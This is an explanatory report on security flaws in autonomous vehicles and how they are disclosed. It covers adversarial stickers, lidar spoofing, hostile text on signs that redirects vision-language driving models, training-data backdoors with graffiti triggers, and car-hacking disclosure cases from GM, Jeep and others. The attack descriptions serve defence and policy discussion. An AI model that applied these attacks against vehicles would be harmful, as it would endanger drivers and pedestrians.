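# Reporting, testing and fixing security flaws in autonomous vehicles and transport AI

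## How automated vehicles are attacked and how security flaws are normally reported

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole job of driving within stated conditions, for example on mapped streets in one city. Robotaxis run on such systems. Driver assistance steers, brakes or displays warnings for a human driver, who remains responsible for the vehicle. Both combine ordinary computer code with machine learning models, which engineers train on large numbers of examples instead of programming rule by rule. One robotaxi company, Waymo, has driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

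Security researchers have attacked automated vehicles for about ten years, mostly to find weaknesses before somebody else does. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) selected 121 papers from 2015 to 2025 on just one type of attack, false or misleading sensor input, for their review *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review). Some attacks on vehicles exploit the kind of programming mistakes found in any connected product. Others need only a printed sticker or a beam of light to mislead the car while its software runs exactly as written.

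### One camera frame, from lens to brakes

As an automated car approaches a crossroads with a stop sign, a camera records many images of the scene each second. Lidar sends out laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from the reflections, while radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, including in fog and rain. Software called middleware passes these readings to the programs that need them. It also schedules the programs so that the safety-critical ones meet their deadlines (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*).

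Perception turns the image into a list of objects. For each object, the detector outputs a box marking its place in the image, a label and a confidence score. For a stop sign, these might be a small rectangle, "stop sign" and 0.9. A vehicle with several sensors also has to combine their data, which engineers call sensor fusion. The software can merge the raw data and then look for objects in the combined data, or it can produce a separate list of objects for each sensor and then match the boxes that overlap enough.

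Tracking links detections across frames, so that the sign in one image is recognized as the same sign in the next. Prediction estimates where the other cars and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. Planning uses these results and the car's own position, obtained from satellite navigation, motion sensors and a map, to choose a path and a speed, for example slowing down and stopping at the line. Control converts the plan into steering, acceleration and braking commands.

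Each stage takes the previous stage's output as correct. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a separate review of 48 studies, treat this as the basic weakness of the design, because if perception misses a sign, the planner never receives it. Sensor fusion helps, since a lidar may detect an object that the camera missed, but an attacker can also target the rule that reconciles the sensors.

Errors do not always pass through every stage of the driving software. Zhang and colleagues trace what happens when an attacker fires laser pulses at a lidar to create a "ghost", a car that isn't there. A ghost within five metres would make the vehicle brake hard immediately, but ghosts are difficult to produce at that range with modern sensors. A moving ghost further away is more practical. If it persists over many frames, tracking gives it a stable history, prediction extends its movement into the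 vehicle's path, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision. In that case the later stages make the error worse. An error that lasts a single frame tends to drop out at tracking.

Real systems no longer keep the stages so far apart. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data, while a vision-language model (a model trained on images and text together) supplies hints about rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle in the road. Another component uses both to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths for the car, and a separate layer checks each path before the car follows it. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further, developing single networks that turn sensor data into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo argues that such networks need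 stronger guardrails, though Axios points out that this argument favours Waymo's long head start. Zhang and colleagues left these newer designs out of their review, so their findings about where errors grow or fade apply most reliably to older, modular systems.

An attacker can interfere with any of several points along this path, including the scene in front of the sensor, the sensor itself, the data passing through the car's computer, and the model long before anyone installs it.

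### Intrusion, deception and tampering

In a software intrusion, the familiar kind of hacking, the attacker gets into a computer and issues commands or alters data. The attacker may get in through the vehicle's internal network, the phone app that unlocks the doors, or the company servers that the whole fleet contacts. This requires a connection by radio, internet or physical plug, plus a usable mistake in the code or a stolen credential. The attacker also needs knowledge of the software, which is sometimes public. Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, two driving systems that researchers often use, are open-source. Curran and colleagues describe one attack in which code injected into firmware (the low-level software of a device) changed sensor data in real time and caused emergency braking or collisions in a system that ran Apollo. In the stop-sign case, an intruder with that access could delete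 the sign from the data without touching the real sign and without the learned model making any mistake.

An attacker can deceive an automated vehicle from outside without breaking into its computers. Curran and colleagues distinguish between changing the environment and injecting a signal straight into a sensor. Gupta and Passerone (2026) collect examples of both in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. One group used a mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the model classified it as 80 km/h. Another designed reflective stickers that mislead a sign-recognition model only under headlights at night. A third used flickering light to create stripes in the camera's image that people at the roadside could not see. The attacker needs a place near the road or a line of sight to the sensor. The knowledge required varies widely. Designing a sticker usually requires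 some model to practise on, while sensor spoofing, which means sending a false signal that a sensor accepts as real, depends on the particular hardware.

Vision-language models can be deceived in a new way, because they respond to written words. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for texts and sign designs that would change the decisions of several research systems, none of them a robotaxi. A sign's colours mattered as well as its wording. In one scene with pedestrians on a crossing, a sign telling the car to go ahead had no effect until its colours were changed. The attack succeeded in up to 81.8% of simulated attempts against DriveLM, a research driving model, and its best success rate on a small robotic vehicle was at least 87%. The attackers never touched the vehicle and could not inspect the model, but they knew the task and the operator's standing instructions,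 which is much more than a passer-by would know.

An attacker can tamper with a system before it is installed by corrupting the training data, the training code or the finished model. The result may be a backdoor, which *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes as a hidden trigger. The system behaves normally on ordinary input and does what the attacker wants only when the trigger appears. For example, an attacker could add stop signs with a certain mark to the training set and label them "speed limit". The finished model would recognize clean stop signs and pass its tests, but fail when someone later put that mark on a stop sign. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses graffiti as the trigger, while *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) uses a pattern of movement by nearby vehicles.

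Backdoor attacks require the most access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that an attacker normally needs control over both the training data and the inputs the model later receives in use. Control of the source code can serve instead, particularly when a company pays somebody else to do the training. The attacker does not need access to the carmaker itself, because developers often build on image-processing components that others have already trained. A backdoor in one of these components is carried into every product that uses it.

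Different people have to deal with each of the three kinds of attack. NIST leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI to traditional cybersecurity, which has decades of experience with them, and reserves its own catalogue for attacks on the machine learning itself. Few experiments have compared the kinds side by side. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) does so on real hardware with a small steering model, measuring how far each attack makes the controls deviate, how much computing power it uses and how responsive the system remains.

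### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a learned model give a wrong output. For example, a few printed patterns, called adversarial stickers, can make a detector miss a stop sign that any driver would still obey. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it detect something that is not there, such as a stop sign on a poster beside an open road.

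In a white-box attack, the person designing the stickers knows everything about the model, including its structure and training data, and can calculate which changes to the image will lower the score for "stop sign" the most. According to NIST, researchers assume such knowledge mainly to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the designer knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and see the results. Many real situations fall between the two, and NIST calls these grey-box.

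Carmakers do not publish their models, so outsiders usually rely on a transfer attack, building the stickers against a public model and hoping that the car's model makes the same mistake. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried this on four cars on sale in the United States. They recreated three published hiding attacks, designed stickers against two public detectors, and drove the cars at 5 mph across an empty rooftop car park towards altered stop signs and 25 mph signs. They tested 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car, three times each. Two combinations worked all three times, and the other 28 never worked. The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%.

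Part of the gap comes from how success is defined. Model-level success means making the detector's output wrong for a frame, while system-level success means changing what the complete vehicle shows or does. In three of the four cars, once the software had registered a sign, it kept that result until the car passed the sign's position, even when the testers hid the sign for a full minute. A hiding attack on such a car therefore has to work at every moment when the detector might register the sign, whereas an appearing attack has to work only once.

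Let *p* be the chance that the attack works at any one moment, and *n* the number of moments. If the moments were independent, a hiding attack would succeed with probability *pⁿ* and an appearing attack with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. They are not quite independent, because neighbouring frames look alike. With ten independent moments, stickers that hide the stop sign 90% of the time at model level would hide it from the system only about 35% of the time, while a false stop sign that fools the detector 10% of the time would fool the system about 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues rescored older hiding attacks with measures that account for this memory, some with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box knowledge.

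Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the stickers fooled only one car, and that car had memory. The only car without memory resisted every sticker.

Success in this test also meant only that a stop-sign symbol failed to appear on a driver's display, which does not establish whether anyone would be hurt. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) objects to the stop-sign scenario because detectors already miss some ordinary signs and signs are sometimes missing altogether, so designers have to build cars that cope. This is a fair objection to worrying about one missed sign, but it is weaker when an attacker can choose the junction and cause the failure in car after car. Curran and colleagues complain that attack papers seldom establish whether the vehicle would do anything dangerous, and too few experiments exist to settle the question in general.

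### The usual life of a software flaw

Ordinary software security has a settled routine for handling flaws, which CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, divides into six phases. Suppose a researcher discovers that a carmaker's phone app lets one customer unlock another's car. The researcher reports this privately to the company, or to an outside coordinator if necessary. An analyst checks that the report is accurate and decides how urgent it is. Engineers develop and test a remedy. The company and the researcher then tell the public about the flaw and the remedy, and finally the remedy goes into the systems people use. CERT/CC adds that the phases can come out of order or repeat, for instance when several companies each have to confirm the same report.

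During this process the flaw usually receives a CVE identifier, a public catalogue number for one specific vulnerability in a product, so that people discussing or patching it know they mean the same flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a coordination service, which aims for the agency, vendor and reporter to publish at the same time, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. In July 2026 CISA and partners in several countries urged software makers to set up coordinated disclosure programmes. WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026) lists the main parts of a programme: a public disclosure policy, a way to sort and fix reported flaws, and a procedure for assigning CVE identifiers.

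Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people act as attackers to find weaknesses. A patch is a software change that removes or limits a flaw. An over-the-air update delivers a software change to vehicles wirelessly. A recall is a formal campaign in which a manufacturer notifies owners of a safety defect and remedies it, sometimes with an over-the-air update.

The phone-app flaw fits the routine because an engineer can find the faulty check in the code, the company controls that code, and correcting the check removes the flaw. The stickers that defeated one car's stop-sign display fit less clearly. Wang and colleagues reported them to the manufacturer, and an analyst there could presumably have repeated the test and watched the symbol fail to appear, but there may be no faulty line of code to correct. The stickers' designers had never seen the car's model and worked from a public one,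 which suggests a weakness that separately trained models share. It could belong to the carmaker, to a supplier that trained the detector, or to nobody in particular. However, the only other car in the test that could recognise stop signs resisted the same stickers, so this manufacturer may have had something specific to repair. Researchers still dispute whether such a weakness counts as a vulnerability in the ordinary sense.

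The fix is the hardest of the three to supply. Engineers can retrain the detector on images of the stickers, which Curran and colleagues say helps considerably against known attacks but may reduce normal performance. Attackers can then design new stickers. NIST warns that widely used learning methods lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often has, and that most protections are used because they seem to work. For hostile text, it is unclear even what kind of fix to attempt, since a car that ignored all writing in the street would also ignore road signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) calls this kind of injection "an unavoidable characteristic of real-world deployment". CERT/CC's older guide, *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, has a heading for awkward cases, "Mitigate What You Cannot Fix", but it is part of a sequence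 that ends with a public notice and an installed remedy. For a sticker that may work on models nobody has tested yet, it is hard to say which products the notice should name or when the remedy is complete.

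## The case for private reporting followed by publication

The routine that suits the phone-app flaw is based on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and either agrees a publication date with the maker or announces one. Supporters argue that the maker needs time to reproduce the flaw and test a remedy, because anyone who reads about it earlier can use it on every car that has it. They also argue that the public needs to know eventually, since owners carry the risk and other companies may have made the same mistake. The date is meant to meet both needs, and a company that expects a write-up in three months has a reason to start work now.

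Private reporting followed by publication replaced two older practices. One was full disclosure, which means publishing everything about a flaw at once. Before companies had procedures for receiving reports, researchers often did this anonymously because they feared prosecution or could find nobody at the company to write to. The argument for full disclosure is that the company can't ignore the flaw and owners learn of it no later than thieves do. This works well for a computer user who can uninstall the faulty program the same day, but a driver can't rewrite a car's firmware and may have no defence except to leave the car parked. In the first weeks, the details are therefore mostly useful to attackers. The exception is a flaw that criminals already exploit, because secrecy then only prevents owners from learning about it.

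The opposite practice was never to disclose flaws publicly. If an attack took skilled people months to devise, a published account could save criminals most of that work. But a company that never expects publicity can keep postponing the repair, and engineers elsewhere learn nothing from the flaw. For some years, reporting a flaw privately and publishing it later was called "responsible disclosure", a name that suggested the duties lay mainly with the researcher. In 2010 Google's security team complained that vendors often didn't take their own duties seriously. Microsoft preferred the word "coordinated", to present the researcher as a partner who discusses the timetable and not just a source of tips.

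### General Motors, Megamos and the Jeep

In 2010, researchers at the University of California San Diego and the University of Washington remotely took over a Chevrolet Impala through OnStar, General Motors' in-car communications system. They could disable the brakes or slam them on at high speed, and controlled nearly everything except the steering, according to UW CSE's *Wired magazine* (2015), an account from the Washington computer science department. The team told GM and federal regulators, and described the attack in papers in 2010 and 2011. It withheld the car's brand and some details to make the attack harder to copy, according to Business Insider's *It took GM 5 years to fix a vulnerability*. Other researchers could read about the attack, but owners could not tell from the papers whether their own cars were at risk.

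In 2011 GM and the network operator Verizon tried to fix the flaw by blocking OnStar units from connecting to any server that did not belong to GM, according to Softpedia's *2009 Chevy Impala owners will be very surprised*. The block failed, and GM eventually repaired the cars with an over-the-air update, which Softpedia dates to early 2015 and Business Insider to late 2014. Either way, millions of vehicles remained vulnerable to a known attack for more than four years.

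UW CSE attributes the delay more to an unprepared industry than to negligence, since the attack was far ahead of its time. The researchers had kept quiet for a similar reason. Softpedia reports that they doubted carmakers could issue a quick fix, but came to favour publicity after watching GM struggle for years. A publication date in 2011 would not by itself have given GM the skills it took years to develop, but it might have made GM develop them sooner or call the cars in to dealers.

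In 2013 Roel Verdult and colleagues planned to publish a paper on a weakness in the Megamos immobiliser, which several popular car brands used. An immobiliser stops an engine from starting unless it recognises a chip in the key. Volkswagen persuaded an English court to block publication, and the dispute lasted two years. Volkswagen's concern was reasonable, because car thieves could use an explanation of how to defeat an immobiliser, and replacing a part in every car is much slower than changing a password. But the injunction didn't fix the weakness, so owners went on relying on the device without knowing how it failed, and any thief who had worked out the weakness independently could still exploit it.

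Unlike the discreet GM demonstration, the Jeep demonstration was highly publicized. On 21 July 2015 *Wired* described how Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had taken over a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while one of the magazine's reporters drove it down a highway outside St. Louis. Hackett (2015), in *Wired Jeep hack*, worried that the stunt would distract readers from the message. Three days after the article appeared, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

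Chrysler had released a patch for the Jeep before the research became public, as Techdirt's *It Only Took GM Five Years To Patch Dangerous Vulnerability* points out. Publicity therefore explains the recall at most. The recall still matters a good deal, since a patch does nothing for an owner who has never heard of it.

### Two car brands, two hours and no names

On 7 November 2026, Shah and Curry described in *Hacking Two Automakers* how they had got into the servers that handled customer logins for two automakers. Both companies managed their accounts with ForgeRock, a commercial identity platform. An administration console on the servers still accepted its default password, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars*. From there the researchers could create a valid login for any customer on the affected systems. If that customer had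 a connected car, they could use the login to locate it, lock and unlock its doors, and start and stop its engine, as the owner could through the app. They demonstrated this on a test car with its owner present.

Shah and Curry found the flaw in early 2026. Both automakers fixed it within about two hours of receiving the report and replaced the affected credentials. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's report *İki otomobil markasında büyük açık* notes that the companies made the entire fix on their servers, so owners had nothing to install.

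The Australian case is less clearly documented. Shah (2026), in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*, describes a separate investigation that began in July 2026. The company had left administrator credentials in code that outsiders could read, and the researchers were able to unlock a car starting from its number plate. iTnews' *Admin creds left in carmaker app opened doors to vehicles*, which draws on an interview with Shah, reports a fix within hours, but Infosecurity Magazine notes that Shah's post gives no date for either the report or the fix. The accounts also disagree on the number of companies. Shah and Curry describe two automakers, while iTnews describes one carmaker with two brands. The two-hour figure is therefore best supported for the American servers, but even there it rests on the researchers' word, because nobody outside knows which companies to ask.

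Curry used to name the automakers whose flaws he disclosed. His *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* listed flaws at Kia, Honda, Infiniti, Nissan and Acura, and its title included Ferrari, BMW, Rolls Royce and Porsche. Both automakers in his 2026 disclosure with Shah asked for anonymity. Curry writes that he and Shah would normally have fought to include the names, but it was a busy time in security and they did not want the companies to divert resources to worrying about the disclosure. OODA Loop's *Flaws in Major Automaker's Dealership Systems Allowed Car Hacking, Personal Data Theft* describes an earlier case, in which a researcher gained administrator access to a platform used by more than 1,000 US dealerships and could unlock and start cars with only a customer's name. That automaker also fixed the flaw and remained anonymous.

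Withholding the companies' names probably doesn't affect the security of the car today, since the flaw has gone and owners have nothing to install. But an owner might reasonably want to know whether somebody used the flaw before the researchers reported it. A victim might have noticed nothing, because an intruder could change an owner's login details without ending their existing session in the app, and could divert the app's notifications to another phone. Neither write-up reports malicious use or states whether the researchers looked for it, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The companies are in the best position to check, but owners and journalists can't ask them to while they remain unnamed.

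Withholding the companies' names also leads people to guess. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* suggested a brand based on the car in the demonstration video. If the guess is wrong, an uninvolved company takes the blame. Prospective buyers cannot find the flaw in the public catalogue either. As the Russian report *Хакеры получили доступ к аккаунтам владельцев двух автобрендов* (2026) explains, it has no CVE identifier because it came from how the companies had set up their servers, not from ForgeRock's product. Curry's reason for leaving out the names is considerate, and it would be strong while engineers were still working on a repair, but it is weaker months after a repair that took two hours.

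### What public pressure can explain

The difference between GM's five years and Chrysler's three days is a poor measure of how much publicity speeds up fixes, because the two periods cover different steps. GM took five years to go from a private report to a complete fix. Chrysler's three days ran from a magazine article about the Jeep to a recall, and the company already had a patch when the article came out. The companies also differed, and by 2015 the idea of hacking a moving car was no longer new.

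Three other flaws that Curry and his collaborators reported are a useful comparison because each let an outsider unlock and start cars remotely. Autoblog's *Hackers found a way to unlock, start cars through Sirius XM* (2022) covers a flaw at Sirius XM, which runs remote services for many car brands. InsideEVs' *Hackers Get Keys to Any Kia With Just A License Plate* covers one in Kia's dealer system. Curry's *Hacking Subaru* describes one that he and Shah found in Subaru's connected-car service on 20 November 2024.

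| Flaw | Where the fix had to go | Time to fix | Company named at first publication | Source for the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM OnStar, 2010 | Cars | More than four years | No | Business Insider |
| Jeep, 2015 | Cars | Patch before publicity, recall three days after | Yes | Techdirt, Hackett |
| Sirius XM, 2022 | Supplier's servers | Within 24 hours | Yes | Autoblog |
| Kia, 2024 | Dealer system | About two months | Yes | InsideEVs |
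| Subaru, 2024 | Company's servers | Within a day | Yes | Sözcü |
| Two unnamed automakers, 2026 | Login servers | About two hours | No | Shah and Curry |

The location of a flaw seems to explain how quickly it was fixed better than publicity does. Four of the five companies that could make the change on their own systems did so within about a day, whether or not the researchers later named them. Kia was slower but still finished before the researchers published. SC Media's *Researchers hacked Kia cars armed with only license plate numbers* reports no known use of the flaw by criminals. Flaws inside cars don't always take years to fix. Researchers reported 14 vulnerabilities to BMW, and the company had its first countermeasures in place less than four months after the discovery. It sent some over the air and offered others through dealers. The researchers published in May 2018, after the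 fixes had begun to reach cars.

The threat of publication may still matter, even when nobody carries it out. By 2026 Curry had published findings about more than a dozen car brands, so a company that received a report from him could expect a write-up. The sample also includes only flaws that researchers eventually made public. If a carmaker ignored a report for years and the researcher gave up, the case wouldn't appear in the table, although such cases would show what happens without pressure.

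Ordinary software offers slightly better evidence, because patching can be compared before and after one organisation introduced a deadline. The Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, and in 2010 it began giving vendors 182 days to fix them. McQueen and colleagues examined its records and found that vendors produced patches faster once the deadline existed, but had no patch for about a quarter of the flaws when the time ran out. A deadline therefore appears to help, but researchers who have promised to publish when it expires will regularly find that the flaw is still unpatched.

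A simple calculation shows the trade-off in publishing an unrepaired flaw. Suppose attackers use a secret flaw *r* times a month, and publication multiplies this rate by *k*. If silence leaves the flaw open for 60 months, roughly as in the GM case, the expected number of attacks is 60*r*. If publication brings the repair forward to six months, the expected number is 6*kr*, so publishing reduces the total as long as *k* is below 10. The six-month figure is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of *k*. In *Research Only?*, Savage, one of the leaders of the GM research, finds little evidence of comparable attacks in the wild after about fifteen years of published demonstrations, so *r* may be very small. But when attacks can affect brakes, people may reasonably refuse to accept even a small number.

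Coordinated disclosure is attractive because it usually avoids this gamble, since publication normally comes after the repair. The gamble returns only if the flaw is still unrepaired on the planned publication date. Someone must then decide whether to publish on that date anyway, and existing schemes differ in who decides.

### Who runs the clock

Two international standards describe the general procedure. ISO/IEC 29147 covers disclosure and recommends publishing selected information at particular points in the process instead of everything at once. ISO/IEC 30111 covers how a company handles a report internally after receiving it. The deadlines for publication, however, have come from the organisations that handle reports. In 2021 CERT/CC allowed 45 days, the security company Rapid7 60, Google's Project Zero team 90, and the Zero Day Initiative 120. McQueen and colleagues found no clear evidence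 for or against some of the established periods. This is not surprising, because fixes range from changing a password to replacing a part.

The Automotive Security Research Group (ASRG) has the most specific timetable for vehicles. Under the ASRG (2025) policy, which took effect on 5 April 2025, the group checks a researcher's report and takes it to the manufacturer, which should acknowledge it within five business days. If the manufacturer has not replied by day 30, ASRG sends a reminder. On day 40 it tries other people at the company, and on day 50 it starts preparing to publish. The standard publication date is day 90, when ASRG also publishes the CVE identifier and credits the researcher if they wish.

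ASRG accepts reports about connected vehicles and the devices embedded in them, phone apps, company servers, charging stations, and the protocols vehicles use to communicate. It excludes attacks that rely on tricking employees, physical attacks that involve taking things apart, and unrelated denial-of-service problems, in which an attacker overloads a system. The Curry and Shah findings would have been in scope, although the final step, publishing a CVE identifier, would have been awkward because their flaw has none.

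As a mediator, ASRG can keep a researcher anonymous and continue to press a company that doesn't answer. It can also assign CVE identifiers, so a manufacturer that disputes a report can't alone decide whether the flaw enters the public record. ASRG promises not to sue people who follow its rules, but it can't make that promise on behalf of carmakers, one of which went to court over Megamos.

Auto-ISAC, whose members include Volkswagen, GM and Toyota, is the car industry's Information Sharing and Analysis Center. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, these centres grew out of a 1998 US presidential directive and exist to pass information about threats and vulnerabilities between companies and government. Auto-ISAC can help one carmaker warn another about a shared problem, but a researcher whose email goes unanswered needs a group more like ASRG. Auto-ISAC does advise its members to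 bring in official third parties, on a voluntary basis, where an incident seems to call for it.

Government guidance also supports this approach but sets no timetable for cars. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, uses its voluntary cybersecurity guidance to encourage manufacturers to adopt disclosure policies. The July 2026 guidance from CISA and its partners is for software makers in general.

Many carmakers already run such programmes. General Motors invites reports through HackerOne, a company that hosts disclosure programmes, and requires researchers to accept its conditions before they start looking. In its first two years the programme attracted about 500 researchers and helped GM eliminate 700 vulnerabilities. Gizmodo Australia's *General Motors Is Expanding Its Bug Bounty Program* (2018) describes how one researcher found a way around the data limits on OnStar's Wi-Fi. GM patched the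 flaw within a few days. It was far less serious than the 2010 flaw, so the two repair times aren't really comparable, but in 2010 GM had no programme to receive the report. The company has also hired Miller and Valasek, who name it as their employer in *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack*, their retrospective on their own demonstration.

The weakness of a maker-run programme is that the maker writes the rules, judges the report and decides on any reward. The carmaker in the Australian case paid Shah and Curry nothing and gave them no public recognition, according to iTnews. Researchers without a reputation and a popular website are less able to accept such treatment and have more need of a mediator.

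A 90-day deadline for publication is a compromise between very different cases. It is far too long for a default password and would have been too short for GM in 2010. In practice, researchers often wait well beyond the repair. After receiving a report of 19 flaws, some of which allowed remote unlocking and engine starting, Mercedes-Benz took its vulnerable services offline within two days and closed all the access flaws within three weeks. The researchers published limited information about six months after their first report. A delay like this after a repair does owners little harm, provided that somebody uses the time to look for signs of earlier misuse. Delay before a repair is more harmful, so a firm publication date is worth having even if the number of days is arbitrary.

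### One part in many makers' cars

All these timetables assume one finder and one maker. But cars use parts and services from many suppliers, and the same flaw can appear in cars from a dozen brands.

A flaw is sometimes easier to repair when carmakers share a supplier. Curry found that he could send commands to cars through Sirius XM's remote services if he knew a car's vehicle identification number, which is often visible through the windscreen. Sirius XM provided these services for Acura, BMW, Honda, Hyundai, Infiniti, Jaguar, Land Rover, Lexus, Nissan, Subaru and Toyota. Curry confirmed the attack on Honda, Acura, Infiniti and Nissan cars and suspected that it would work on the rest. Sirius XM told Autoblog that it had resolved the flaw within 24 hours of the report. Because the flaw was in Sirius XM's own system, the company could fix it without asking each carmaker to do anything.

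In the ForgeRock case, the supplier had no faulty product to patch, because its guidance already told customers to remove or protect the console. Each customer had to correct its own servers. Other companies that use the platform may have left the same console open, and a private report to two automakers doesn't warn them. This is a good argument for publishing technical detail even after the original flaw is gone. It also makes the decision to name the product but not the carmakers look more sensible, since an engineer at a third company needs to know which software to check, but not who else left the console open. The same detail can help an attacker find companies that haven't checked, so the argument depends on defenders reading the write-up and acting on it first.

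An alarm system that car dealers fit shows how far removed a part can be from anyone responsible for it. *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines add-on systems that drivers control by Bluetooth and installers wire into a car's door locks, ignition and immobiliser. At least 2.2 million cars are open to an attack that unlocks their doors, according to UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers*. Most came from Honda, Toyota, Mazda, Ford and Jeep dealerships in Southern California from 2017 onwards. Acrisure, which sells the devices, released a patch on 20 July 2026.

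Many owners don't know they have the device. Yu and colleagues explain that a dealer may have installed it before the sale and the buyer may never have activated it, and that resales have spread the cars across the United States and into Canada. The carmakers didn't build the part and may have no record of which cars contain it, so UC San Diego tells drivers to look for a sticker with "KARR" or "SWDS" on the driver's window. A private report was enough to get the patch written, but without publicity many of the people who need it would have no reason to look for it.

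Flaws in shared parts are hardest to disclose when each carmaker has to test and install its own version of the repair. Publishing when the first company is ready exposes the other companies' customers. If the researcher waits for all of them, the slowest company sets the date, and the faster ones can't tell customers what they fixed without revealing the flaw in cars that are still unrepaired. A fixed deadline prevents an endless wait but leaves the slowest company's customers exposed if it misses the date. Litigation can override the deadline. Several brands used the Megamos immobiliser, and Volkswagen's injunction kept the paper about its flaws from customers of all those brands.

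## Whether a weakness in a driving model can be reported like a software bug

When Shah and Curry reported a console that still had its default password, the automakers' engineers knew what to change. When stickers defeat a stop-sign detector, the code may have no fault, and the weights (the numbers that determine the model's output) may be exactly as training left them. Security specialists disagree about whether such a weakness should get a CVE identifier.

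NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models usually shouldn't get CVEs. A model is a file of weights that does nothing until another program loads it, and many vulnerabilities attributed to models are in that program. For example, an attacker who hides malicious code in a model file exploits the software that opens it, and converting the file to a safer format removes the risk. Tampering with weights or training data is a supply-chain problem, which companies can address by checking where their files came from. NVIDIA regards a model's statistical behaviour, including its tendency to make mistakes on hostile input, as a property of machine learning in general rather than a malfunction, because the model is applying its weights as trained.

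It offers a comparison with a database. In an SQL injection attack, somebody types database commands into a website's search box, and the website passes them unchecked to the database, which returns private records because it is built to answer such commands. The fault is in the website, which should have rejected the text.

NVIDIA proposes asking two questions before assigning an identifier to a model. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended job in a way that violates a security property (confidentiality, integrity or availability). The second is whether the problem is particular to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA's answer to both is almost always no. An entry saying that hostile input can fool a certain detector would be true of every detector, and users would have no corrected version to install. Filling the catalogue with such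 entries would make it harder for people to find the ones they can act on.

NVIDIA also sells computers on which carmakers run driving software, so it benefits commercially from a rule that places the fault in customers' applications. The rule doesn't free it of all responsibility, because software frameworks stay in scope and NVIDIA writes some of them.

This position leaves more room for reporting flaws in cars than its title suggests. One of NVIDIA's examples is a model that reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign. NVIDIA attributes the failure to the application, which did not detect or limit the hostile input, and says that any identifier should be assigned to the application. A car's driving software is an application, so if stickers make the stop-sign symbol disappear from one carmaker's display, that carmaker's software could receive an identifier without anyone having to decide whether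 its weights are defective.

The remedies NVIDIA suggests for applications, such as controlling access and monitoring queries, suit a model behind a website better than one in a car. A carmaker can't control access to a camera that points at a public street, where anyone can put up a printed image. But it can check the output, for instance by comparing the signs the model detects with a map.

The problem may also sometimes be particular to one product. The stickers that worked for Wang and colleagues hid a stop sign from one car but not from its competitor, even though every detector may be vulnerable to some sticker. Similarly, any ordinary program written in certain languages might contain a buffer overflow, in which it writes more data into a piece of memory than the memory can hold, but each overflow that somebody finds still gets its own identifying number.

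### Trying out identifiers for algorithms and models

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) examines what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE identifiers. Some of the researchers work at CERT/CC, which issues these identifiers, so they could compare the rules with how people apply them in practice.

They began with gradient descent, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, which adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the model's errors. CERT/CC had already warned in note VU#425163 that an attacker can force arbitrary mistakes from classifiers trained this way, but the note had no CVE identifier. The CVE rules in force in 2020 largely let whoever issued an identifier decide what counted as a vulnerability, but they were stricter about how many identifiers to issue. If a secure way to implement something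 existed, each product that failed to use it got its own identifier. Otherwise, one identifier covered all affected products. Nobody knows a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so a single identifier would have covered a large part of modern AI.

Spring and colleagues concluded that the note deserved a CVE identifier by the letter of the rules. Several of CERT/CC's analysts were unhappy with this because nobody owns gradient descent, so nobody is responsible for fixing it, and because some models never receive input from an attacker. Many organisations also require their staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE identifier, but the only known remedy was to add layers of protection around the model. These analysts preferred an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a separate catalogue that lists types of mistake instead of specific cases. CWE-1039 already covers recognition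 systems that handle adversarial input badly.

The analysts and NVIDIA largely agree about algorithms, and they seem to be right, because a carmaker learns nothing useful from a notice that covers every neural network.

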